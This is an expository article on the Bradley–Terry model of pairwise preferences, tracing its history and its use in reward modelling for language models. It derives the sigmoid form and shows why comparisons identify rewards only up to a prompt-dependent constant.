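# The Bradley-Terry model of pairwise preferences and why only reward differences matter

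## Pairwise preference data and the idea of a choice model

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model of choices between two items. It assigns each item a positive number, called its strength, and uses the strengths of two items to calculate the probability that a judge prefers one to the other. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, with a tasting of roast pork as an example. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists chess, wine tasting, university rankings, journal citations and the development of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, among its later uses. Developers of language models show people two answers to the same question, record which one they prefer, and use the Bradley–Terry model to turn many such choices into scores.

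Pairwise preference data records which of two items a judge chose. For a language model, each record is a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of a prompt $x$ (the question or instruction), the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. Data sets can also hold longer rankings, numerical ratings or critiques. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pairs remain common because they are simple and map naturally onto probability models of choice. The judge may be an ordinary annotator, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also lists expert raters, AI feedback and programs that verify the result of a task.

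A triple records which response was preferred, but not how much better it was or whether either response was good.

### Why people compare and do not score

In *Paired Comparisons*, a survey of the method he helped to found, Bradley (1982) recommends it for experiments with no natural measuring scale, especially those involving judgments of taste, smell, colour and sound. Tasters find it easier and less tiring to compare two samples at a time than ten.

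Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the same reasoning to machine learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without giving them the score. Instead, contractors watched two clips of behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred, usually within three to five seconds. They could also call the clips equally good or impossible to compare. The researchers chose this format mainly because they found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them consistently.

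That observation comes from their own practice, not from their experiment, which used a simulated judge that knew the true reward and, unlike any human, was perfectly consistent. On the robot tasks, a system that learned from this judge's comparisons did much better than one that learned from the judge's exact scores. On the Atari games, neither format was consistently better. The researchers think comparisons probably did better on the robot tasks because the size of the rewards varied a lot, which makes exact scores hard to fit. So comparisons can help with fitting even when the judge is perfectly consistent.

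### Why the same pair gets different answers

The psychologist Louis Thurstone built his theory of measurement on this inconsistency. He wrote in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that an observer who judges the same two handwriting specimens on successive occasions will not always prefer the same one. Neither judgment can be marked as a mistake, because there is no correct answer to check it against. The theory uses proportions of similar judgments rather than correct ones, as Thurstone noted in *Three Psychophysical Laws* (1927).

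Groups of judges split as well. In a taste test that Bradley reprints, variation 2 of a product won 112 of 140 comparisons against variation 1, which won the other 28. A rule that the better item always wins cannot describe such data, because a single vote for the worse item refutes it. Describing the data requires a choice model, a rule that gives, for each pair of items, the probability that one is chosen over the other.

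Judges can also split because they want different things. In the pork example from 1952, two tasters each compared roasts from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. Diet 1 won one of its ten comparisons with the first taster and seven of its ten with the second. In the pooled results, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times, which looks like near indifference. Bradley reports a test statistic of 1.07 for differences among the diets, assuming the tasters agree, and 8.30 for disagreement between the tasters. By the standard approximation, which is rough for thirty tastings, chance alone would produce a value of 8.30 or more less than 2% of the time. Both tasters may well have had clear preferences that the pooled figures hide.

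The same thing can happen with thousands of annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooled comparisons yield a single score that depends on how the developers sampled the comparisons and on the model and loss function they chose, so the score is not a neutral "human preference".

### The model in its original form

Write $\pi_i$ for the strength of item $i$. The probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

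$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 with probability 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The odds are 3 to 1, the ratio of the strengths. Strengths of 300 and 100 give the same probability. Bradley and Terry noticed that multiplying every strength by the same positive number leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they fixed the scale by requiring the strengths to add up to 1.

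The formula restricts the pairwise probabilities. Four items form six pairs, and without the formula each pair could have its own probability, unrelated to the others. The model computes all six from three free numbers (four strengths, minus one because their scale is arbitrary). With ten items, it has nine free numbers for 45 pairs.

For the taste test, Bradley finds the strengths that maximize the probability of the recorded votes. They are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143 for variations 1 to 4. The table compares the votes with the probabilities these strengths imply.

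| Comparison | Votes for the first-named | Observed share | Probability under the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 112 of 140 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 3 against 1 | 39 of 54 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 4 against 1 | 34 of 57 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 2 against 3 | 46 of 63 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 2 against 4 | 47 of 58 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 3 against 4 | no comparisons | – | 0.62 |

The gaps are small. Chance alone would produce a misfit at least this large about 36% of the time, and Bradley sees no reason to doubt the model here. The model also gives a preference probability for variations 3 and 4, which nobody compared. In his experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well. When it didn't, one or more items often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

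As one option's strength grows relative to the other's, the formula's probability that people choose the stronger option approaches 1, but people still make mistakes however obvious the better option is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random. With this assumption, strengths of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.725 instead of 0.75, and no probability can exceed 0.95.

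### From handwriting and chess to language models

Thurstone's model came first, in 1927. It uses the normal distribution, so it differs from the formula above, but Thurstone already called the origin of its psychological scale arbitrary and suggested giving one of the specimens the value zero.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo arrived at the strength formula through chess. In the usual tournament, as he describes it in *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (English translation, 2001), every player meets every other equally often, and the number of wins settles the ranking. He wanted a method for tournaments in which some pairs play more often than others. According to Glickman (2013), in *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo stated the formula without deriving it and tried it on the New York tournament of 1924, scaling the strengths to add up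 to 100.

Few others noticed the paper. Scholars disagree on whether to date it to 1928 or 1929, and according to David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, statisticians became aware of it only in the mid-1960s. Bradley and Terry did not cite it when they published the same formula in 1952. Neither did Arpad Elo, whose chess ratings, used in the United States from the early 1960s, rest on the same model. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula from an axiom about choices among any number of options, which is why some authors call it the Bradley–Terry–Luce model.

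In 2017 Christiano and colleagues replaced the table of strengths with a neural network. A table works when the same items are compared repeatedly, as with four foods or twenty chess players, but a robot's movements or a language model's responses rarely repeat exactly. The network computes a score from an item's content, so it can also score items that no person has compared. Researchers soon applied the approach to text.

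### From comparisons to a trained policy

The resulting procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It involves a few terms that need explaining.

A **reward model** is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward $r(x, y)$. The strength of the response is $\exp(r(x, y))$, so the reward is the logarithm of the strength, and the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two rewards. Strengths of 3 and 1 correspond to rewards of about 1.10 and 0. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000) quotes Bradley and Terry's advice to judge differences between items by the logarithms of their strengths. Developers fit the network by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each triple is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network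 gave to the annotator's actual choice. A probability of 0.75 gives a loss of 0.29, and one of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39.

A **policy** is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. (The letter $\pi$ customarily stands for strengths in the older literature, but from here on it means a policy, as is customary in newer work.) The **reference policy** $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from which training starts.

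The **KL divergence**, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of the reference policy. For a given prompt, let the policy produce response $y$ with probability $p_y$ and the reference policy with probability $q_y$. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y p_y \log\frac{p_y}{q_y}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. Suppose only two responses are possible and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.37, and one that always produces the first has a divergence of 0.69.

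The **KL penalty** is this divergence times a positive weight $\beta$ (beta). Training maximises the average reward minus the penalty. Suppose the two responses have rewards of 1.10 and 0, and beta is 1. The reference policy then scores 0.55, the 0.9 and 0.1 policy scores 0.62, and the policy that always gives the better response scores only 0.41, because its penalty outweighs its extra reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for using the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, so a policy that moves far from them may get high rewards that don't reflect the quality of its responses. The penalty also keeps the responses varied, whereas without it the policy might give only a few high-reward answers.

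In order, the steps are these:

1. Developers train a language model on high-quality example answers. The result serves as the reference policy.
2. They sample two responses to each prompt from that model, and annotators mark the one they prefer.
3. They fit a reward model to the triples.
4. They train the policy to produce responses with a high reward, subject to the KL penalty.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that developers typically use a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO or GRPO for the last step. It also points out that the third step cannot represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because it gives each response a single reward. Rafailov and colleagues' own method skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the triples, but it still relies on a choice model such as Bradley–Terry.

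RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks whose results a program can verify. RLHF is still the main method for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

Annotators in this procedure supply only choices, and the rewards are inferred using a model that gives the same probabilities for strengths of 3 and 1 as for 300 and 100. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to an average of zero, noting that the learning problem left their position "underdetermined". With language models, even more is left undetermined, because each comparison stays within one prompt. Multiplying the strengths of all responses to one prompt by 10, and of all responses to another by 1,000, would not change the probability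 of any choice in the data. Yet the fourth step trains a policy on the rewards themselves. We therefore need to know what comparisons can tell us about rewards, what they leave undetermined, and whether the undetermined part affects the policy.

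## From a ratio of exponentials to a sigmoid of a difference

With unlimited data, comparisons determine a reward function up to an additive constant for each prompt. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and starts with the Bradley–Terry formula, written with rewards in place of strengths.

### Deriving the sigmoid form

A strength must be positive, but a neural network can output any real number. Using $\exp(r)$ as the strength solves this, because an exponential is always positive. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, write $r_1$ for the reward $r(x,y_1)$ and $r_2$ for the reward $r(x,y_2)$. The formula becomes

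$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r_1)}{\exp(r_1) + \exp(r_2)}.$$

Now divide the top and the bottom by $\exp(r_1)$. The top becomes 1, and so does the first term at the bottom. Dividing exponentials subtracts their exponents, which gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(r_2 - r_1)}$$

$$= \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-[r_1 - r_2])}$$

$$= \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + \exp(-t))$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any real number to a probability between 0 and 1. In this model, its only input is the reward difference.

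Suppose two responses to prompt A have rewards of 2.0 and 0.5. Their strengths are 7.389 and 1.649, and the ratio form gives 7.389/(7.389 + 1.649) = 0.818. The sigmoid form uses only the reward difference, 1.5, and gives the same result, $\sigma(1.5) = 0.818$.

### What a reward difference means

Let $p$ be the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$. The probability of the opposite choice, $1 - p$, has the same denominator in the ratio form, so the denominators cancel in the odds:

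$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\exp(r(x,y_1))}{\exp(r(x,y_2))} = \exp(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)).$$

Taking logarithms of both sides shows that the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, equal the reward difference.

| Reward difference | Odds for the first response | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 20.1 to 1 | 0.953 |

Each extra unit of reward difference multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Starting from a difference of 0, the probability rises by less each time, first by 0.231, then by 0.150 and then by 0.072. Negative differences give the complementary probabilities, so a difference of −1 gives 0.269.

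The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. An error of 0.2 in a reward difference therefore changes the probability by at most 0.05. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses this bound to show that a reward model with small errors in its scores also has small errors in its preference probabilities. The converse is false, because a model whose scores are all 10 too high still gives the correct probabilities.

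### Why a prompt-dependent term cancels

Let $f$ be any function that assigns a number to each prompt, and add $f(x)$ to the reward of every response to $x$. In the ratio form, $\exp(r + f)$ equals $\exp(f)\exp(r)$, so every term contains the same factor:

$$\frac{\exp(r(x,y_1) + f(x))}{\exp(r(x,y_1) + f(x)) + \exp(r(x,y_2) + f(x))} = \frac{\exp(f(x))\,\exp(r(x,y_1))}{\exp(f(x))\,[\exp(r(x,y_1)) + \exp(r(x,y_2))]}.$$

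The factor $\exp(f(x))$ cancels and leaves the original probability. Bradley and Terry noticed that multiplying both strengths by the same positive number doesn't change the probability. Adding a number to both rewards has the same effect, because each strength is the exponential of a reward. For example, multiplying strengths of 3 and 1 by 100 adds $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$ to both rewards.

In the sigmoid form, as in the proof in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the term subtracts away:

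$$[r(x,y_1) + f(x)] - [r(x,y_2) + f(x)] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Adding 10 to both rewards for prompt A gives 12.0 and 10.5. The strengths grow to about 163,000 and 36,000, but the difference is still 1.5 and the probability is still 0.818.

The shift can differ between prompts. If two responses to prompt B have rewards of −1.0 and −1.8, adding 20 to both leaves their difference at 0.8.

| Prompt | Shift | Rewards | Difference | Probability |
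|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 2.0 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| A | +10 | 12.0 and 10.5 | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| B | none | −1.0 and −1.8 | 0.8 | 0.690 |
| B | +20 | 19.0 and 18.2 | 0.8 | 0.690 |

Before the shifts, both responses to A had higher rewards than both responses to B. The shifts reverse this order but leave the preference probability within each prompt unchanged. If annotators had to choose between the better response to A and the better response to B, they would choose the response to A with probability 0.953 under the original rewards and 0.001 under the shifted ones. But each comparison in the data is between responses to the same prompt, so we cannot tell from the data which set of rewards is right.

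Collecting longer rankings does not help either. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. In this model, a judge picks the best response with a probability proportional to its strength, then picks the best of the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. Add a third response with a reward of 0 to prompt A. The judge ranks the responses in the order 2.0, 0.5, 0 with probability

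$$\frac{7.389}{7.389 + 1.649 + 1} \times \frac{1.649}{1.649 + 1} = 0.458.$$

Adding 10 to all three rewards multiplies every number in both fractions by $\exp(10)$, and the result is again 0.458.

The prompt here means everything the two responses share, including any earlier conversation. In *A-IPO* (2025), the reward depends on the prompt and on an intent behind it, so comparisons determine the reward only up to an added term that can depend on both.

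### Why nothing else cancels

The proof so far leaves open whether some other change to the rewards could also preserve every probability. To settle this, take two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ that give the same probability for every pair of responses to every prompt:

$$\sigma(r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2)) = \sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)).$$

The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so two different inputs never produce the same output. The inputs must therefore be equal:

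$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Rearranging puts each response on its own side:

$$r'(x,y_1) - r(x,y_1) = r'(x,y_2) - r(x,y_2).$$

This holds for any two responses to $x$, so $r' - r$ has the same value, $f(x)$, for all of them. Then $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$, so the two reward functions differ by a term that depends only on the prompt.

The same step gives a way to calculate rewards from probabilities. The proof in *PITA* (2025) inverts the sigmoid to obtain

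$$r(x,y) = r(x,y') + \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. For prompt A, a probability of 0.818 gives log-odds of 1.5. If the weaker response has a reward of 0.5, the stronger one has 2.0. If the weaker one has 0, the stronger one has 1.5. *PITA* uses this freedom by giving a reward of zero to one response per prompt, the one that a chosen policy produces when it always takes the most probable next piece of text.

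The argument requires exact probabilities, which only unlimited data could provide, but it would work with any strictly increasing function of the difference in place of the sigmoid. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability to $0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(t)$, where $t$ is the reward difference. A difference of 1.5 then gives a probability of 0.786 instead of 0.818. The log-odds no longer equal the reward difference, but the probabilities still determine the rewards up to $f(x)$ if the error rate is known.

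### Equivalent rewards

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ equivalent if

$$r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$$

for some function $f$. This relation sorts all reward functions into classes that do not overlap. Every reward function is equivalent to itself, with $f = 0$. If $r$ differs from $r'$ by $f$, then $r'$ differs from $r$ by $-f$. And if $r'$ in turn differs from a third function by $g$, then $r$ differs from that function by $f + g$.

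Their Lemma 1 states that two reward functions from the same class induce the same preference distribution under the Plackett–Luce model, and hence under Bradley–Terry. They describe this as a well-known problem with such models and use it in the theory behind Direct Preference Optimization, together with a second lemma about the policies that equivalent rewards produce. Lemma 1 covers only one direction. With the converse above, it implies that unlimited comparisons would identify the class but never a single member of it. For 1,000 prompts with four responses each, there are 4,000 rewards. Comparisons can determine 3,000 independent differences, which leaves 1,000 numbers free, one per prompt.

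*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves related results for agents that act over many steps. A judge compares trajectories, which are records of the agent's situations and actions. The trajectory's return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less, replaces $r$ in the Bradley–Terry formula. Comparisons of complete trajectories then cannot distinguish the original rewards from ones that add the same constant to every return, or from ones that differ only on steps the agent can never reach.

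Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between trajectories with different starting points, so the constant must be the same for every starting point. If the trajectories in each comparison shared a starting point, as compared responses share a prompt, the constant could differ between starting points.

They also consider a judge who compares fragments of trajectories, including an empty one. The constant then disappears because an empty fragment contains no rewards, so its return is zero, and the log-odds of another fragment against it give that fragment's return. Preference data for language models, however, normally contain no response whose reward is known in advance.

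### Changes that do alter the probabilities

Doubling the rewards for prompt A doubles their difference, which raises the probability from 0.818 to 0.953. Doubling a reward squares the corresponding strength, so the odds go from about 4.5 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

A term that depends on the response generally does not cancel. Suppose a developer adds 0.01 to the reward for every word, and the responses to prompt A are 100 and 200 words long. The rewards become 3.0 and 2.5, and the probability falls to 0.622. The bonus would cancel only if the two responses had the same length. *A-IPO* adds a term that rewards each response for its similarity to the intent. The log-odds then shift in proportion to the difference between the two similarities.

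Non-linear transformations also change the difference, by an amount that depends on the arbitrary zero point. Squaring 2.0 and 0.5 gives 4.0 and 0.25, with a probability of 0.977. The rewards 12.0 and 10.5 are equivalent to the first pair before squaring, but squaring them gives 144 and 110.25, with a probability so close to 1 that a judge would practically never choose the weaker response.

| Change to the rewards for prompt A | New rewards | Difference | Probability |
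|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| Add 10 to both | 12.0 and 10.5 | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| Double both | 4.0 and 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.953 |
| Add 0.01 per word | 3.0 and 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| Square both | 4.0 and 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.977 |

The same response has the higher reward in every row, so a test that only counts how often a reward model scores the preferred response higher would not distinguish between these five versions on this pair.

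### Where the unit of reward comes from

Doubling changes the probabilities because the standard model fixes the slope of the sigmoid. A difference of 1 always means odds of 2.72 to 1, which defines the unit of reward. Chess ratings use the same curve with a much smaller unit, the Elo point. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes this choice of scale explicit by deriving Bradley–Terry from a model based on the logistic distribution. In that model, the preference probability is $\sigma(\mu/s)$, where $\mu$ corresponds to the reward difference and $s$ is a scale parameter. The standard model sets $s$ to 1. With $s = 2$, a probability of 0.818 would correspond to a difference of 3.0.

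If the slope is unknown as well, the unit disappears. Write the model as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\alpha\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]),$$

with a positive slope $\alpha$. Rewards of 2.0 and 0.5 with a slope of 1 give a probability of 0.818. So do rewards of 4.0 and 1.0 with a slope of 0.5. No amount of data can separate the two descriptions.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves this for choices among any number of options, in a model where $\alpha$ measures how sensitive a decision-maker is to differences in expected utility. If we multiply every utility by a positive number $a$ and then add a number $b$, the added number contributes the same factor, $\exp(\alpha b)$, to every option and cancels, while $a$ appears only in the product $\alpha a$. The paper fixes both the zero and the unit by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility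 of 1. Under this convention, the rewards for the two responses to prompt A would become 1 and 0, and the slope would become 1.5.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, face the same ambiguity when they infer what an individual user wants. They describe each response by several known scores and assume that the user's reward is a weighted sum of them. The model divides the reward difference by a temperature, so a higher temperature flattens the sigmoid. Multiplying all the weights and the temperature by the same positive number changes no probability. They remove this ambiguity by requiring the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. For example, if the ratios of weight to temperature inferred from the choices are 3 and 1, the weights must be 0.75 and 0.25 and the temperature 0.25.

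The temperature cannot be set to 1, because the score differences in each comparison are also rescaled so that the largest has size 1. The weighted difference then lies between −1 and 1, so at that temperature the model could never give a probability below 0.27 or above 0.73, however consistently the user chose.

In research on human feedback, the slope is called the rationality coefficient, and it describes how precisely a person's choices follow the rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the usual model assumes a value of 1. It reports that estimating the coefficient improved reward learning in experiments, but the estimate requires a calibration reward function, meaning rewards already known from another source. Without one, a careful judge who sees small differences in quality produces the same data as a careless judge who sees large ones.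 Relative precision is easier to establish when two judges share the same rewards. If one chooses the better response to prompt A with probability 0.818 and the other with probability 0.953, the second judge's slope is twice the first's.

As the slope grows, the sigmoid approaches a step, and the judge almost always chooses the response with the higher reward. In the limit, the choices reveal only the order of the rewards, because any two numbers in the right order predict them equally well. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons can therefore contain more information than error-free ones. When the slope is known, how often the judge chooses the lower-reward response shows how far apart the two rewards are. They caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

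*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if every pair has its own free slope, any values that put each compared pair in the right order can reproduce the probabilities. For example, the three responses to prompt A have rewards of 2.0, 0.5 and 0, so the log-odds are 1.5 for the first against the second, 2.0 for the first against the third and 0.5 for the second against the third. Values of 3, 2 and 1 produce the same log-odds with slopes of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. If each pair also has its own free added term, any values fit, so the probabilities no longer determine even the order. Although setting a shared slope to 1 only chooses a unit, giving all pairs the same slope is an assumption about the judges, and the sizes of the reward differences depend on it.

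## Theories of choice that lead to the exponential form

Many increasing functions could turn a reward difference into a probability, and the algebra alone gives no reason to prefer the sigmoid. The reasons come from psychology. Luce derived the formula from a rule about how people choose from larger and smaller sets of options. Other psychologists derived it by assuming that people pick whatever seems best at the moment, and that how good an option seems varies at random.

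### Luce's choice axiom

Suppose a café offers coffee, tea and milk, and customers choose them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the milk runs out, Luce's axiom requires the odds of coffee over tea to stay at 5 to 3, so the probability of choosing coffee becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625 and the probability of choosing tea becomes 0.375.

In general, let $T$ be the full set of options, $S$ a smaller set taken from it, and $p_S(i)$ the probability that a person who may choose from $S$ chooses $i$. The axiom states that

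$$p_S(i) = \frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)}.$$

Hamilton and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the axiom. Suppose a person first narrows $T$ down to $S$ and then chooses $i$ from $S$. The probability of ending up with $i$ is $p_S(i)\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)$. Luce argued that for a simple decision this product should not depend on $S$. When $S = T$ the product is $p_T(i)$, so it must equal $p_T(i)$ for every choice of $S$, and rearranging gives the axiom. He thought that complex decisions probably would depend on how people group the options along the way.

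Strengths follow in one step. Choose any positive number $\kappa$ and define $v_i = \kappa\, p_T(i)$. (The letter $v$ stands for strengths here, because $\pi$ now means a policy.) Multiplying the top and bottom of the axiom by $\kappa$ gives

$$p_S(i) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{k \in S} v_k}.$$

When $S$ contains only $i$ and $j$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, and the odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ are $v_i/v_j$. Conversely, any set of positive strengths gives probabilities that satisfy the axiom. With $\kappa = 10$, the strengths of the three drinks are 5, 3 and 2.

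The axiom gives ratios of strengths, and the exponential appears only when we write each strength as $\exp(r)$ so that ratios of strengths become differences in reward. The drinks then have rewards of 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69. Doubling $\kappa$ to 20 adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to each reward, and multiplying $\kappa$ by any positive number $c$ adds $\log c$. For language models, each prompt has its own set of responses and therefore its own $\kappa$, so the added amount is the term $f(x)$, which can differ from prompt to prompt.

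The axiom is a strong assumption because it makes the odds of choosing one option over another independent of what other options are available, and people do not always choose that way.

### Gumbel noise and the logistic difference

In a random utility model, each option has a fixed reward, but the person compares noisy scores. The score of response $y_1$ is $u_1 = r_1 + \varepsilon_1$, that of $y_2$ is $u_2 = r_2 + \varepsilon_2$, and the person picks the higher one. Suppose that the two noise terms are independent and that each follows the Gumbel distribution,

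$$P(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp(-\exp(-x)).$$

This distribution is lopsided, with a longer tail above its peak than below.

To find the probability that $y_1$ wins, write $v_1 = \exp(r_1)$ and $v_2 = \exp(r_2)$. The score of $y_2$ is at most $x$ with probability

$$P(u_2 \le x) = \exp(-\exp(-(x - r_2))) = \exp(-v_2 e^{-x}).$$

The same formula holds for $u_1$ with $v_1$ in place of $v_2$. Its derivative is the density of $u_1$, which is $v_1 e^{-x}\exp(-v_1 e^{-x})$. For $y_1$ to win with a score of $x$, its own score must be $x$ and the other must be lower. Multiplying the density by the probability and integrating over all values of $x$ gives

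$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} v_1 e^{-x} \exp(-(v_1 + v_2)e^{-x})\,dx.$$

Now substitute $t = e^{-x}$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \int_0^{\infty} v_1 \exp(-(v_1 + v_2)t)\,dt = \frac{v_1}{v_1 + v_2}.$$

Here the exponential of the reward is a consequence of the noise, whereas Luce's axiom left it as a choice of notation.

Response $y_1$ wins when $\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1$ is less than $r_1 - r_2$, and we have just found that this happens with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables therefore has the sigmoid as its distribution function, which makes it a logistic distribution.

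With more than two options, each extra competitor $k$ adds its strength $v_k$ to the sum in the exponent, which gives Luce's formula for a set of any size. Yellott (1977) credits this result to Eric Holman and Anthony Marley in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*.

Gumbel noise has a mean of about 0.58, which cancels when options are compared because it is the same for every option. Yellott points out that a random amount also cancels if every option receives the same amount. For example, if an annotator is in a generous mood and scores both responses higher by the same amount, the choice stays the same. The undetermined term can therefore vary between comparisons as well as between prompts.

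### When the noise has to be Gumbel

Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick showed in 1957 that a model with independent noise gives the Bradley–Terry probabilities for pairs if and only if the difference between the two noise terms follows a logistic distribution. Gumbel noise has this property, and so does Gumbel noise with its sign reversed. The mathematician R. G. Laha constructed a less obvious example in 1964. Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on Laha's distribution, whose formula fills at least a page.

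Yellott proved that a model whose noise terms are independent and share one distribution agrees with Luce's axiom on choices from all pairs and triples only if the noise is Gumbel. For example, with the three responses to prompt A, whose rewards are 2.0, 0.5 and 0, ordinary and reversed Gumbel noise give the same choice probabilities for every pair but different probabilities for the choice among all three.

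| Choice | Gumbel noise | Reversed Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 over 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| 2.0 over 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 0.5 over 0 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| 2.0 as best of three | 0.736 | 0.776 |
| 0.5 as best of three | 0.164 | 0.153 |
| 0 as best of three | 0.100 | 0.071 |

Yellott conjectured that choices among three options would identify any noise distribution, apart from its position and scale. Yellott later disproved this in a note, with an example of two different distributions that give the same probabilities for all such choices. The result for Gumbel noise still holds. A developer who collects only pairs needs to assume that the difference between the two options' noise terms is logistic, and cannot check whether the noise itself is Gumbel.

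Yellott also gives a reason to expect Gumbel noise. Suppose the café puts out $k$ identical cups of coffee, $k$ of tea and $k$ glasses of milk, and a customer may take one. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should not depend on $k$. Among models with independent noise of one common distribution, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this. The best of $k$ Gumbel scores again has a Gumbel distribution, moved up by $\log k$, and this shift cancels because it is the same for every drink. If the noise had an upper limit, the noise in the best score for each drink would approach that limit as $k$ grew, and the probability of choosing the drink with the highest reward would approach 1.

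Another argument, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to Thompson and Singh (1967), treats a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. If the sensation is their average, it is approximately normal. If it is the strongest of them, it approaches a Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of stimuli. Both arguments make Gumbel noise plausible, but neither is evidence that human judgments contain it.

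### Random judgments or different judges

The derivation leaves the source of the noise unspecified. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, propose an interpretation in which no individual decision is random. Each response has a fixed reward, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator always prefers the response with the higher total. The randomness comes from drawing annotators from a population whose members have different biases. If the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows the logistic distribution across that population, the share of annotators who prefer $y_1$ is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$.

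This assumption is consistent if all the biases are independent Gumbel variables with the same scale, because the difference between any two of them is then logistic. The bias difference between responses 1 and 3 is the sum of the differences between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3. The sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic, but Sun and colleagues point out that these two differences are dependent, since both involve the bias towards response 2.

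They add that the same formula follows from the opposite assumption, that the scores are fixed and the outcome is random. A probability of 0.818 can therefore mean that about 82% of annotators would always prefer the first response, or that every annotator would prefer it about 82% of the time. Asking each annotator once cannot distinguish these cases, but asking the same people again could. Both seem to happen in the older data. Thurstone described observers who changed their minds about the same two handwriting specimens, and Bradley's two pork tasters appeared to have different tastes.

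If annotators differ in stable ways, an annotator's biases toward the two responses in a pair may not be independent. An annotator who dislikes long answers will mark down two long responses by similar amounts, so much of the bias cancels when they are compared, but it does not cancel when a long response is compared with a short one. The spread of the bias differences would then vary from pair to pair, and so would the slope of the sigmoid.

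### Thurstone's normal noise

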